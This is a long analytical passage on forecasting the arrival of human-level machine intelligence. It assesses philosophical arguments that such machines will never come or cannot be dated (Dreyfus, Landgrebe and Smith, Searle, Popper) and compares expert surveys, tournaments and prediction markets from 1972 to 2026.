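The check has its own weakness, because nobody can rerun history. Historians disagree about whether the Greeks could have industrialized. Pomeranz accepts that societies without fossil fuels could not have risen much above the level of Rome or Song China. If he is right, the Greek example is less plausible than Armstrong and colleagues suppose.

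Pomeranz accepted much less of what Morris inferred from that level. Morris called it a "hard ceiling", which a society must break through or else decline, and compared it with the crisis he expected this century. Pomeranz pointed out that the evidence consists of Rome and Song China, and that "generalizing from two cases is a risky business". He also saw no way to recognize such a ceiling except in hindsight. Other societies may have reached similar limits and muddled through, in which case nobody would have identified a ceiling there. Hanson's dates have a similar problem. His model put the arrival of industry in 2020 or 2060 depending on whether he included the twentieth century, so an economist in 1900 could not have known where in the pattern the world stood.

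Chance also plays a part in Morris's own account. He argued that Europe got past the ceiling partly because China and Russia had subdued the steppe nomads, whose invasions had helped to bring down earlier empires. Pomeranz replied that some of those campaigns were close. The Mongols could have won, so the timing of industrialization might have depended on a few battles, though he doubted that the nomads mattered so much to Britain.

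Even a breakthrough that arrives on time can take very long to spread, though the speed varies widely in Morris's history. Farmers in the hills of southwest Asia were growing crops by about 9000 BC, but people in what is now Iraq did not master the irrigation they needed to farm there until about 5000 BC. Guns, by contrast, crossed Eurasia in about 40 years. Pomeranz doubted that most of the world's poor would fully share in Kurzweil's future, and thought Morris had overlooked them by comparing only the leading regions of East and West.

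Slow adoption of new technology matters more for Hanson's and Roodman's dates than for most survey dates. Hanson and Roodman forecast world output, which can't surge until many people are using the technology, whereas ESPAI asked when machines *could* do every task. If the next surge requires HLMI, a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043 would imply at least a 50% chance of HLMI by then. That doesn't follow if something else could cause the surge, as Hanson allowed.

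## Weighing the arguments that it will never come or cannot be dated

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that HLMI will come and that present evidence bears on when. Some philosophers reject the first assumption and some reject the second. Someone who thinks machines will never reach human level would tick "never" on Müller and Bostrom's form, which is an extremely confident forecast because it gives every year a probability of zero. Someone who thinks machines may reach human level, but that nobody can know when, would have to leave the form blank and so would make no forecast. Dreyfus, who refused to fill in the form, had mostly argued that machines would never reach human level.

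### Dreyfus on context and skill

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do things that children can do, such as reading sentences, recognising patterns and playing games. He set aside whether a computer could love or be conscious. Research in most of these areas had begun with a quick success and then stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and learned mainly how complicated language is. A much-praised chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

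Dreyfus traced the trouble to three things that people do and programs didn't. People take in cues without consciously examining them, as when a chess player notices that a rook has no defender. They see which features of a problem matter. They also leave words vague until the situation requires more precision. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

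To show that cleverer programming wouldn't help, Dreyfus considered betting on horses. A computer could weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, perhaps better than the average gambler. But the result might depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and the list of facts that might matter has no end. A machine can't check them all, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. A second program for picking out the relevant facts would need its own way to tell what is relevant, and so would a third. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have needs, often vague ones, that make some things stand out before any reasoning begins.

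His example for language came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, readers know that the "pen" in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out, since nobody could supply it with everything people know about the world.

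In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus put more weight on the body. He argued that much human skill is knowing how to cope with a situation, and that no one could turn this knowledge into a set of rules. In 2012 he was still warning against what he called, after Bar-Hillel, the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to treat early success as proof that a project is on the way to its goal, like assuming that someone climbing a hill will eventually reach the sky.

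### Dreyfus's four areas in 2026

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas, so his claims are easier to check than most philosophers'.

| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionaries, memorising nonsense syllables | Success | Success |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading typed pages | Success | Success |
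| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Little success without human help | Better than the best players at chess and go, and proofs of famous conjectures |
| Non-formal | Translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Good performance at all three |

Dreyfus turned out to be wrong on the last two rows. Current language models interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence without difficulty. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a hostile reply from MIT, also attributes to him the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people.

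Dreyfus wrongly generalized from the programs he examined to all digital computers. He assumed that a digital computer can use only facts that someone has made explicit, one by one. That was true of those programs. But a neural network, which also runs on digital hardware, learns from data, and nobody writes down a list of facts for it to search. Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, compare the patterns that the game-playing system AlphaZero learned with Dreyfus's unexamined cues, because the system seems to respond to the whole board instead of a few key pieces.

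Dreyfus had come close to seeing this possibility. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that naturally worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Both men thought this might require a different kind of machine, but a different kind of software was enough. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished a school of AI that used logic from one that used statistics and saw itself as a simplified science of the brain. His 1965 objections hold up well against the logic school, but the systems of 2026 came from the statistical one.

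His point about seeing what matters still has some force. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own faulty set-up for a finding, an error a good researcher would have avoided. But the same systems often pick out the essential feature of a problem, so this looks like unreliability, which is a reason to expect human-level machine intelligence later rather than never.

The first-step fallacy is a real fallacy, but Dreyfus concluded too much from it. Early success doesn't prove either that a path leads to the goal or that it stops short. The comparison with a hill also assumes that we already know where the goal is. In 1965 Dreyfus said where the path would end, and machines have since gone well beyond that point.

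### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who has built commercial AI systems, and the philosopher Barry Smith gave the most developed recent argument for "never" in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce what it does.
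3. A machine that equalled human intelligence would need such a model.
4. So there will be no such machine.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Landgrebe and Smith point out that complex systems keep changing, and that what they do next depends on their whole history and surroundings. Past data are therefore not a fair sample of how these systems will behave, and a machine trained on those data will eventually meet situations its training didn't cover. The example Landgrebe and Smith favour is conversation, because speakers keep changing the subject, their purposes and even what their words mean.

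If the second premise is true, it threatens Chalmers's argument from brain emulation. It matters less for HLMI in general, because the third premise is doubtful. Engineers built chess programs that beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Under the survey definitions, a machine only has to be able to do the work.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the work itself, such as talking to people, belongs to a complex system. That makes their argument testable, and the early results count against it, since most judges took GPT-4.5 for a human. Those conversations were short, and a job that lasts for years under changing conditions is a harder test. But human workers also have only past experience to go on, and they often misjudge new situations. HLMI requires a machine to cope about as well as they do, so showing that no machine can cope perfectly doesn't rule out HLMI.

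Older impossibility arguments contain the same mistake. Gödel's theorem establishes that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true sentence it can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the sentence is true, so no machine can equal a mind. Armstrong and colleagues argue that Lucas tacitly assumes a real computer program resembles an ideal reasoner who instantly knows everything its logic implies. Neither programs nor people are like that, and people can also hold inconsistent beliefs and still reason. Armstrong and colleagues respond similarly to Bruce Edmonds's proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. His result still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

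### Why the Chinese Room sets no date

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is probably the best-known philosophical argument against AI, and people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect HLMI late or never. Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a person does, and himself locked in a room, carrying out its instructions by hand. He would produce the same answers without understanding Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand it either.

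Searle's story begins with a machine that already performs as well as a human, so it can't show that nobody will build one. Searle said explicitly that even a computer that behaved in every way like a person would lack understanding. Someone who agrees with him can consistently give Carrier's dates of 2020, 2040 and 2080, or any others. The argument would affect a date only if the milestone required real understanding, and none of the five survey definitions does.

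Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions behind Searle's paper. The first was that the AI of his day, which manipulated symbols with labels such as "red" and "block", would fail because the labels conveyed no understanding. The second was that philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meanings might help AI designers. The third was that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that copied only what the mind does. In 2014 they considered the first two correct and said it was too early to judge the third.

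The first claim has held up. The evidence they gave for the second, that researchers had moved away from symbolic AI, doesn't show that philosophy helped, since engineers could have changed methods simply because other methods worked better. The third now looks doubtful. Neural networks take some inspiration from the brain, but they are programs running on ordinary chips, and Searle said such programs could not understand.

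### How Dreyfus beat the founders of AI

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They planned to work on language, abstraction, problem solving and self-improvement, and thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these in two months.

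Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth forecast would have looked like the most reliable one available. The organisers had built computers and programming tools, they divided the problem sensibly, and they had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. They went wrong by trusting human intuition about which tasks are hard. Computers already did mathematics that only very able people could do, so parsing an English sentence seemed within reach. The plan also assumed that intelligence needs very little of the brain's capacity, since the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory.

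Dreyfus had no background in computing and relied mainly on his own judgment, but he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that machine translation would fail because of ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible person in 1965 would have sided against Dreyfus and been wrong.

The criticism of Dartmouth is a little harsh, because the organisers promised only an advance on one or more problems. By 1957, according to Dreyfus himself, a program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic, which arguably counts as such an advance. Herbert Simon's predictions are a better test. In 1957 Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997,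 forty years later. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem, in 1996. If that result is important enough to count, the second prediction took about as long to come true.

Simon's forecasts were badly wrong for the first few decades, and Dreyfus was right to doubt them. Over sixty years, however, machines did what Simon had predicted and passed the limits Dreyfus had set for them. A forecaster who shared Dreyfus's scepticism about the next ten years and Simon's confidence about the long run would have been more accurate than either.

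Dreyfus was also less of an outsider than his profession suggests, because he relied heavily on people inside the field who had reported their own failures. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation, and Shannon had helped to organise Dartmouth. The most useful lesson for anyone choosing whom to believe may be that a philosopher can read a field's technical papers closely and take its discouraging results seriously, as Dreyfus did and many enthusiasts had not.

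One success doesn't show that philosophers in general predict better, though a journalist once reported that Armstrong's research suggested they do, even compared with computer scientists. A reader objected online that the data contained no such breakdown. Armstrong replied that he would instead have said that there were some pretty good philosophical arguments about AI, while predictions of dates seemed "uniformly ungrounded". He added that he wouldn't have praised philosophical arguments as a class, given how often philosophers have argued from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible. The case studies can't show that philosophers predict better either. Armstrong and colleagues chose five famous predictions, and Dreyfus's is famous partly because so much of it came true, while philosophers who were equally confident and wrong are easier to forget.

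### Predicting ideas that nobody has had

The classic source for the second claim, that nobody can date HLMI, is Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was attacking thinkers, including Marxists, who believed they had found laws of historical destiny. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that therefore nobody can predict the course of history. The second step is nearly a point of logic, because if we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

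In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre uses a story to illustrate the argument that inventions cannbe predicted. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, then realises that there is nothing left to predict, because describing the wheel has already invented it.

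The physicist David Deutsch applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He was certain that AI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain. But he thought that building one requires an understanding of how minds create knowledge that nobody yet had. He said that only one idea might be missing. If he was right, nobody could predict from hardware trends when that understanding would come.

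MacIntyre's story depends on describing the wheel by its parts. If the forecaster had predicted "something that lets one person move a load that now takes four", the friend would have understood before anyone had invented the wheel. The survey definitions likewise describe HLMI by what it can do, so people can discuss the date without first inventing the machine.

Popper's argument is also compatible with estimating probabilities. A patent office can predict fairly well how many applications it will receive next year, even though nobody can say what the discoveries will be. There is less evidence for predicting when a single missing idea will arrive, but Davidson derives a probability from base rates, using only the record of past attempts. Popper said that his argument didn't rule out every kind of social prediction. It does rule out deducing the date from a law of history, and it counts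 against giving an exact year with great confidence.

The argument does affect how wide a forecast should be. Suppose that HLMI needs one more idea, which is equally likely to turn up in any year until somebody has it. If we keep Carrier's median wait of 29 years from the end of 2011, the chance of arrival within n years is

P(T ≤ n) = 1 − 2^(−n/29).

The probability then reaches 10% after about 4 years and 90% after about 96, so Carrier's answer would become roughly 2016/2040/2108 instead of 2020/2040/2080. Someone also unsure of the yearly chance should spread the dates further. By this standard his range was too narrow, unless he thought steady work would be enough.

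Unpredictability widens the range of possible dates in both directions, which people who appeal to it tend to overlook. If the missing idea really is unpredictable, it could arrive next year. The argument that "nobody can know when it will come, so it won't come soon" contradicts itself, because the second half is a forecast.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues wrote that predictions of the date would be much less reliable if building AI were as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They used the hypothesis as their example of a problem that requires insight.

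The Riemann hypothesis was still open in February 2026, when a survey, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), called it perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve it but had found a related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

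On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

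Armstrong and colleagues were right about the timing. Three months beforehand, a well-informed magazine could see no progress towards a proof. That doesn't mean a forecaster had nothing to offer. In 2014, after 155 years without a proof, Laplace's rule would have given

12 / (155 + 12 + 1) ≈ 7%

for a proof by the end of 2026. That was a usable probability, and the event was unlikely by it but hardly astonishing. A forecaster who had followed AI's results in mathematics through 2026 could reasonably have gone much higher.

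The proof also counts against the idea that machines are incapable of deep insight. Dreyfus had held that difficult proofs require human intuition, with the computer only working out the details. But Claude had human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report in *Quanta* that Alpöge spent months guiding it, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

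If AI can produce insights in such numbers, progress that depends on them may become more regular, even though no one can predict which problem will be solved next. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the goal is exact and a computer can reject a bad proof without anyone having to understand it. Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the argument within two days, but it still relied on the Lean code for thirteen steps that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical terms. Researchers have no such automatic check for a new idea about making AI as dependable as a good employee. They have to build the system and try it on real work, which takes longer and gives a less certain result.

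Solving the hypothesis also does not mean that HLMI has arrived. AI met the standard that Armstrong and colleagues had used to illustrate extreme difficulty while still failing at parts of an ordinary research job. A forecaster in 2014 who expected any machine that met this standard to manage the job as well would have repeated the Dartmouth organisers' mistake of judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people.

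## Comparing answers across surveys and forecasts, 1972 to 2026

Most people who are asked for a date give one, whatever Popper's argument implies. A few of the answers given over the past 54 years form a trend, but many others differ mainly because the surveyors asked about different machines or different futures.

### Three early polls

The oldest known poll dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported 67 British and American computer scientists' estimates of the number of years until a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He wrote that forecasters had no objective basis yet, so he could only record opinions. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

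Michie published the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom later reprinted them as percentages.

| Years until the milestone | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | More than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | 0 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 25 |

These figures add up to 62, not 100. They also don't work as rounded percentages of 67 people, because eleven people would be 16% and twelve would be 18%, so no number of people gives 17%. They make more sense as counts, with five of the 67 people skipping the question. Grace also treats them as counts in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), though she puts the total at 63.

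The median answer was fifty years, which gives a date of 2022. If the figures are counts, the median holds even if all five missing people thought the machine would never be built. If they were percentages, 38% of the group would be missing, and enough doubters among them would push the median past fifty years. The date is rough in any case. Grace points out that people seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected the machine in 35 years might have chosen 50.

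These 67 researchers were less hopeful than most later groups, despite early AI researchers' reputation for expecting quick success. Grace compares their estimate of fifty years with the thirty to forty years that most surveys have found since. The reputation comes from public statements, and MIRI's collection contains only eleven other statements from before 1980.

The next poll was in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College on the fiftieth anniversary of the original summer study. The audience, which included many prominent researchers and all the surviving participants from 1956, voted on wireless handsets. The organisers never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

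| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

No other group has been so doubtful, but the wording probably explains part of the result. On the same day, 89 people voted on when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. About half said within fifty years, and only 21% said never. Many of them apparently took "every other aspect" to include more than thought. Someone who believes that a machine will never have feelings could vote "never" on the first question and still expect machines to do everybody's work. The 41% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 4% in Müller and Bostrom's own survey who answered "never" when asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely.

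In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. The respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous. They gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. These dates span 15 years, although a headline writer could describe any of the three milestones as "human-level".

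### ESPAI's three dates

ESPAI is the best series for following opinion over time, because Grace and her colleagues have kept the questions almost identical. In 2016 and 2022 they wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added four venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details they could find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

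| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two venues | — | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 authors at two venues | 2029 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 2027 | 2047 |

Most of the shift came in the 15 months between the second and third surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the wider invitation list doesn't explain the shift. Chance doesn't explain it either, at least among people who were given probabilities and asked for years, the only group for which they tested it.

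It is harder to tell what the respondents had changed their minds about. Dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This contrast is partly arithmetic, because a task expected in eight years can't come thirteen years closer. But between 2016 and 2023, dates for 15 of 18 repeated tasks moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. The shift in the HLMI date looks more like a change in researchers' general outlook than something they worked out from their dates for nearer tasks.

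Some response bias remains. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average person to respond, and in all three surveys they expected HLMI sooner than people who had studied in North America. A representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Grace also ran a round in 2024. In October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon", but none appear to have come out by December 2026. The newest published ESPAI answers are therefore three years old and predate most of the systems that people now argue about.

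### The 2022 tournament

LEAP's organisers had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated in teams for four months. They were rewarded for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median forecasts in a post written with the organisers.

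| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the last two columns puts the 50% year at about 2056 for all experts and 2077 for superforecasters. These figures are rough because the group of experts was small and everyone had to predict one philosopher's standards as well as the technology. Forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

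Forecasts in the same tournament again depended heavily on the milestone. Participants also estimated when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median year was 2046 for experts, ten years earlier than their date for Bostrom's verdict, and 2060 for superforecasters, seventeen years earlier than theirs.

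After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that transforms the world just as deeply. Superforecasters said 13% and experts 25%. The earlier answers about Bostrom imply roughly 42% and 61% for the same year. If the release of ChatGPT affected the later figures, it should have raised them. The stricter definition is the most likely reason for the drop, although far more people answered the second time, and they received no reward for careful answers.

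### LEAP's 2050 and what it converts to

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to LEAP's panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The experts' conditional median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

To find the year in which the experts' unconditional chance reaches 50%, divide by the chance that AGI arrives at all:

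0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

The answer is the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated. That is halfway between 50%, reached in 2050, and 75%, reached in 2065, so the year is about 2057. The Institute's summary gives no quartiles for superforecasters, but if their answers were spread like the experts', their date would be about 2054. Both conversions combine medians of separate answers, so they could be off by a few years.

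Such percentages are easy to misread, as an earlier LEAP result shows. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the organisers had misreported the answers, because the experts had been asked to estimate the share of panelists who would later choose that description. If everyone is confident that about 23% of the panel will say "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will say so is close to zero. The AGI question avoids this problem because experts are asked for the chance that more than half will agree.

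LEAP has published only one round of AGI dates, but it has asked twice about AI's importance in 2040. Participants rated it on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the rise. The rise was modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

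### Prediction platforms, safety researchers and laboratories

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the site's AGI question had drawn nearly 2,000 responses, and that in February 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was fifty years away. But over the year to February 2026, the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

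80,000 Hours finds the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires general skill with robots, though a machine could do most office work without it. It also finds the definition too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a machine could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Superforecasters who follow AI closely also give early dates. In January 2023 a group called Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, as Hadshar reports. Three months earlier the XPT superforecasters had given 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for the same years. The two groups' estimates were close for 2100 but differed thirtyfold for 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI as a machine that passes a hard Turing test against a very able person with access to experts, which can explain only some of the gap.

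Also in February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related work answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk. It asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people do. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran only from 2031 to 2036. Such a self-selected group would probably have given early dates under almost any definition of the milestone.

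Other interested groups give similar dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gave 2032 as their best guess for AGI and were 90% confident it would arrive by 2040. The gap between their best guess and their 90% date is eight years, compared with forty years between Carrier's 50% and 90% dates.

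Laboratory leaders have given the earliest dates. At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts LEAP's slower forecasts with this prediction and with Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours argues that these leaders know the next generation of systems better than anyone and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. They also have products to sell and money to raise, and have tended to be too optimistic.

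Their employees share much of this confidence. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, but they show that the median employee expected this ability by 2030 and the median US adult expected it later. The AGI-09 attendees, who were enthusiasts in their own time, had estimated 2045 for Nobel-level research.

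### The answers side by side

"About" marks a year estimated by linear interpolation between published figures. A dash means that the surveyors didn't ask for the information or that the published summaries omit it.

| Asked | Respondents | Milestone | Assumption | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists (Michie) | Adult human intelligence | — | — | 2022 | — |
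| 2006 | AI@50, 123 votes | Every aspect of human intelligence | — | — | After 2056 | — |
| 2009 | AGI-09, 21 people | Turing test; Nobel-level research | — | — | 2040; 2045 | — |
| January 2011 | Oxford conference, 35 people | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No catastrophe that halts progress | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Late 2011 | Carrier | Roughly human-level | No such catastrophe; perhaps no wars | 2020 | 2040 | 2080 |
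| 2011–13 | Kruel's interviewees, 20 people | Two wordings | Two wordings | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, like a typical human | No major disruption of science | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | Every task, better and more cheaply | No major disruption of science | — | 2061 | — |
| 2019 | AI researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | Every or almost every task | — | — | 2060 | — |
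| Summer 2022 | ESPAI, 738 people | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | — |
| October 2022 | XPT experts, 12–15 people | Bostrom affirms AGI | — | About 2033 | About 2056 | After 2100 |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 27–32 people | Bostrom affirms AGI | — | About 2039 | About 2077 | After 2100 |
| October 2023 | ESPAI, 2,778 people | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | After 2110 |
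| February 2026 | Metaculus | Four tests, including robotics | — | — | 2033 | — |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Over 90% of 2025 jobs | — | — | 2033 | — |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Top-tenth professional, non-physical work | None | Before 2039 | About 2057 | After 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same | None | — | About 2054 | After 2100 |

The safest comparisons are between rows that share a question, as the three ESPAI rows do, or between groups within one survey. For other comparisons, readers have to check the definitions, which published reviews sometimes mix up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes the 69-year gap between ESPAI's two questions, but defines HLMI as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording is Müller and Bostrom's, and it describes a machine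 that would be much easier to build. 80,000 Hours writes as if the XPT superforecasters had used the Metaculus definition, although none of the XPT's four tests involved a robot.

The waits implied by the table's 50% column run from seven years to more than fifty, so they don't support the common complaint, mentioned by Müller and Bostrom, that people always expect AI "in 25 years or so". Among published AI researchers, the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

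### Whether the answers of 2011–13 still agree with anyone

Carrier's estimate of 2040 matches both Müller and Bostrom's median and the answer from the 2023 ESPAI respondents who, like him, were given probabilities and asked for years. His agreement with them is weak confirmation, because at least one of a few dozen interviewees is likely to land near any later result. The agreement between the two surveys is more interesting, but they agree much less than the matching dates suggest.

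ESPAI's milestone is much harder than Müller and Bostrom's, so its respondents should expect Müller and Bostrom's machine by 2040, and probably much earlier. Müller and Bostrom's overall date of 2040 depends heavily on the people they recruited at AGI conferences. The most-cited AI authors in their survey, who most resemble ESPAI's sample, gave 2050. Published researchers' estimates therefore seem to have moved from 2050 for the easier machine to 2040 for the harder one. This is one of the better comparisons across surveys because the condition and the form of the question were the same. It is still limited, since only 29 of the most-cited authors answered in 2013.

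The Oxford conference's 2050 has held up better. It equals the LEAP experts' conditional median, but the Oxford date excludes only futures in which a global catastrophe halts progress, while the LEAP date excludes every future without AGI before 2100. Under the Oxford condition, the LEAP median would fall between 2050, if catastrophe accounts for all of the 20% chance of no AGI this century, and 2057, if it accounts for none of it.

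The definitions are also fairly close, since both leave out physical work, though LEAP's is stricter in some respects. A gap of zero to seven years is small compared with the forty-year range of the middle half of the Oxford answers. But the agreement is between 35 people at one conference and a panel recruited differently, and it could easily be luck.

The early groups were more confident that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by late this century. Carrier, Kruel's interviewees and Müller and Bostrom's respondents all reached 90% by 2080 or sooner, while LEAP's experts reach only 80% by 2100. Part of the difference comes from the condition that no catastrophe intervenes. If catastrophe again accounts for all of the remaining 20% in LEAP's forecast, linear interpolation puts its experts' 90% year at about 2086, close to Carrier's. Müller and Bostrom's 90% year of 2075 also excludes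 the 28 answers of "never". After both adjustments, little firm disagreement remains.

The widest gap among comparable dates is within 2026. In February the AI safety leaders gave 2033, and by May the LEAP experts' answers implied 2057. Most of this 24-year gap probably comes from who was asked. Physical work can't explain it, because only the safety leaders' milestone included such work, and several of them said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. LEAP's higher standard may add some years, but hardly two decades for people who expect progress as fast as the safety leaders do.

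## Scoring the answers as the years pass

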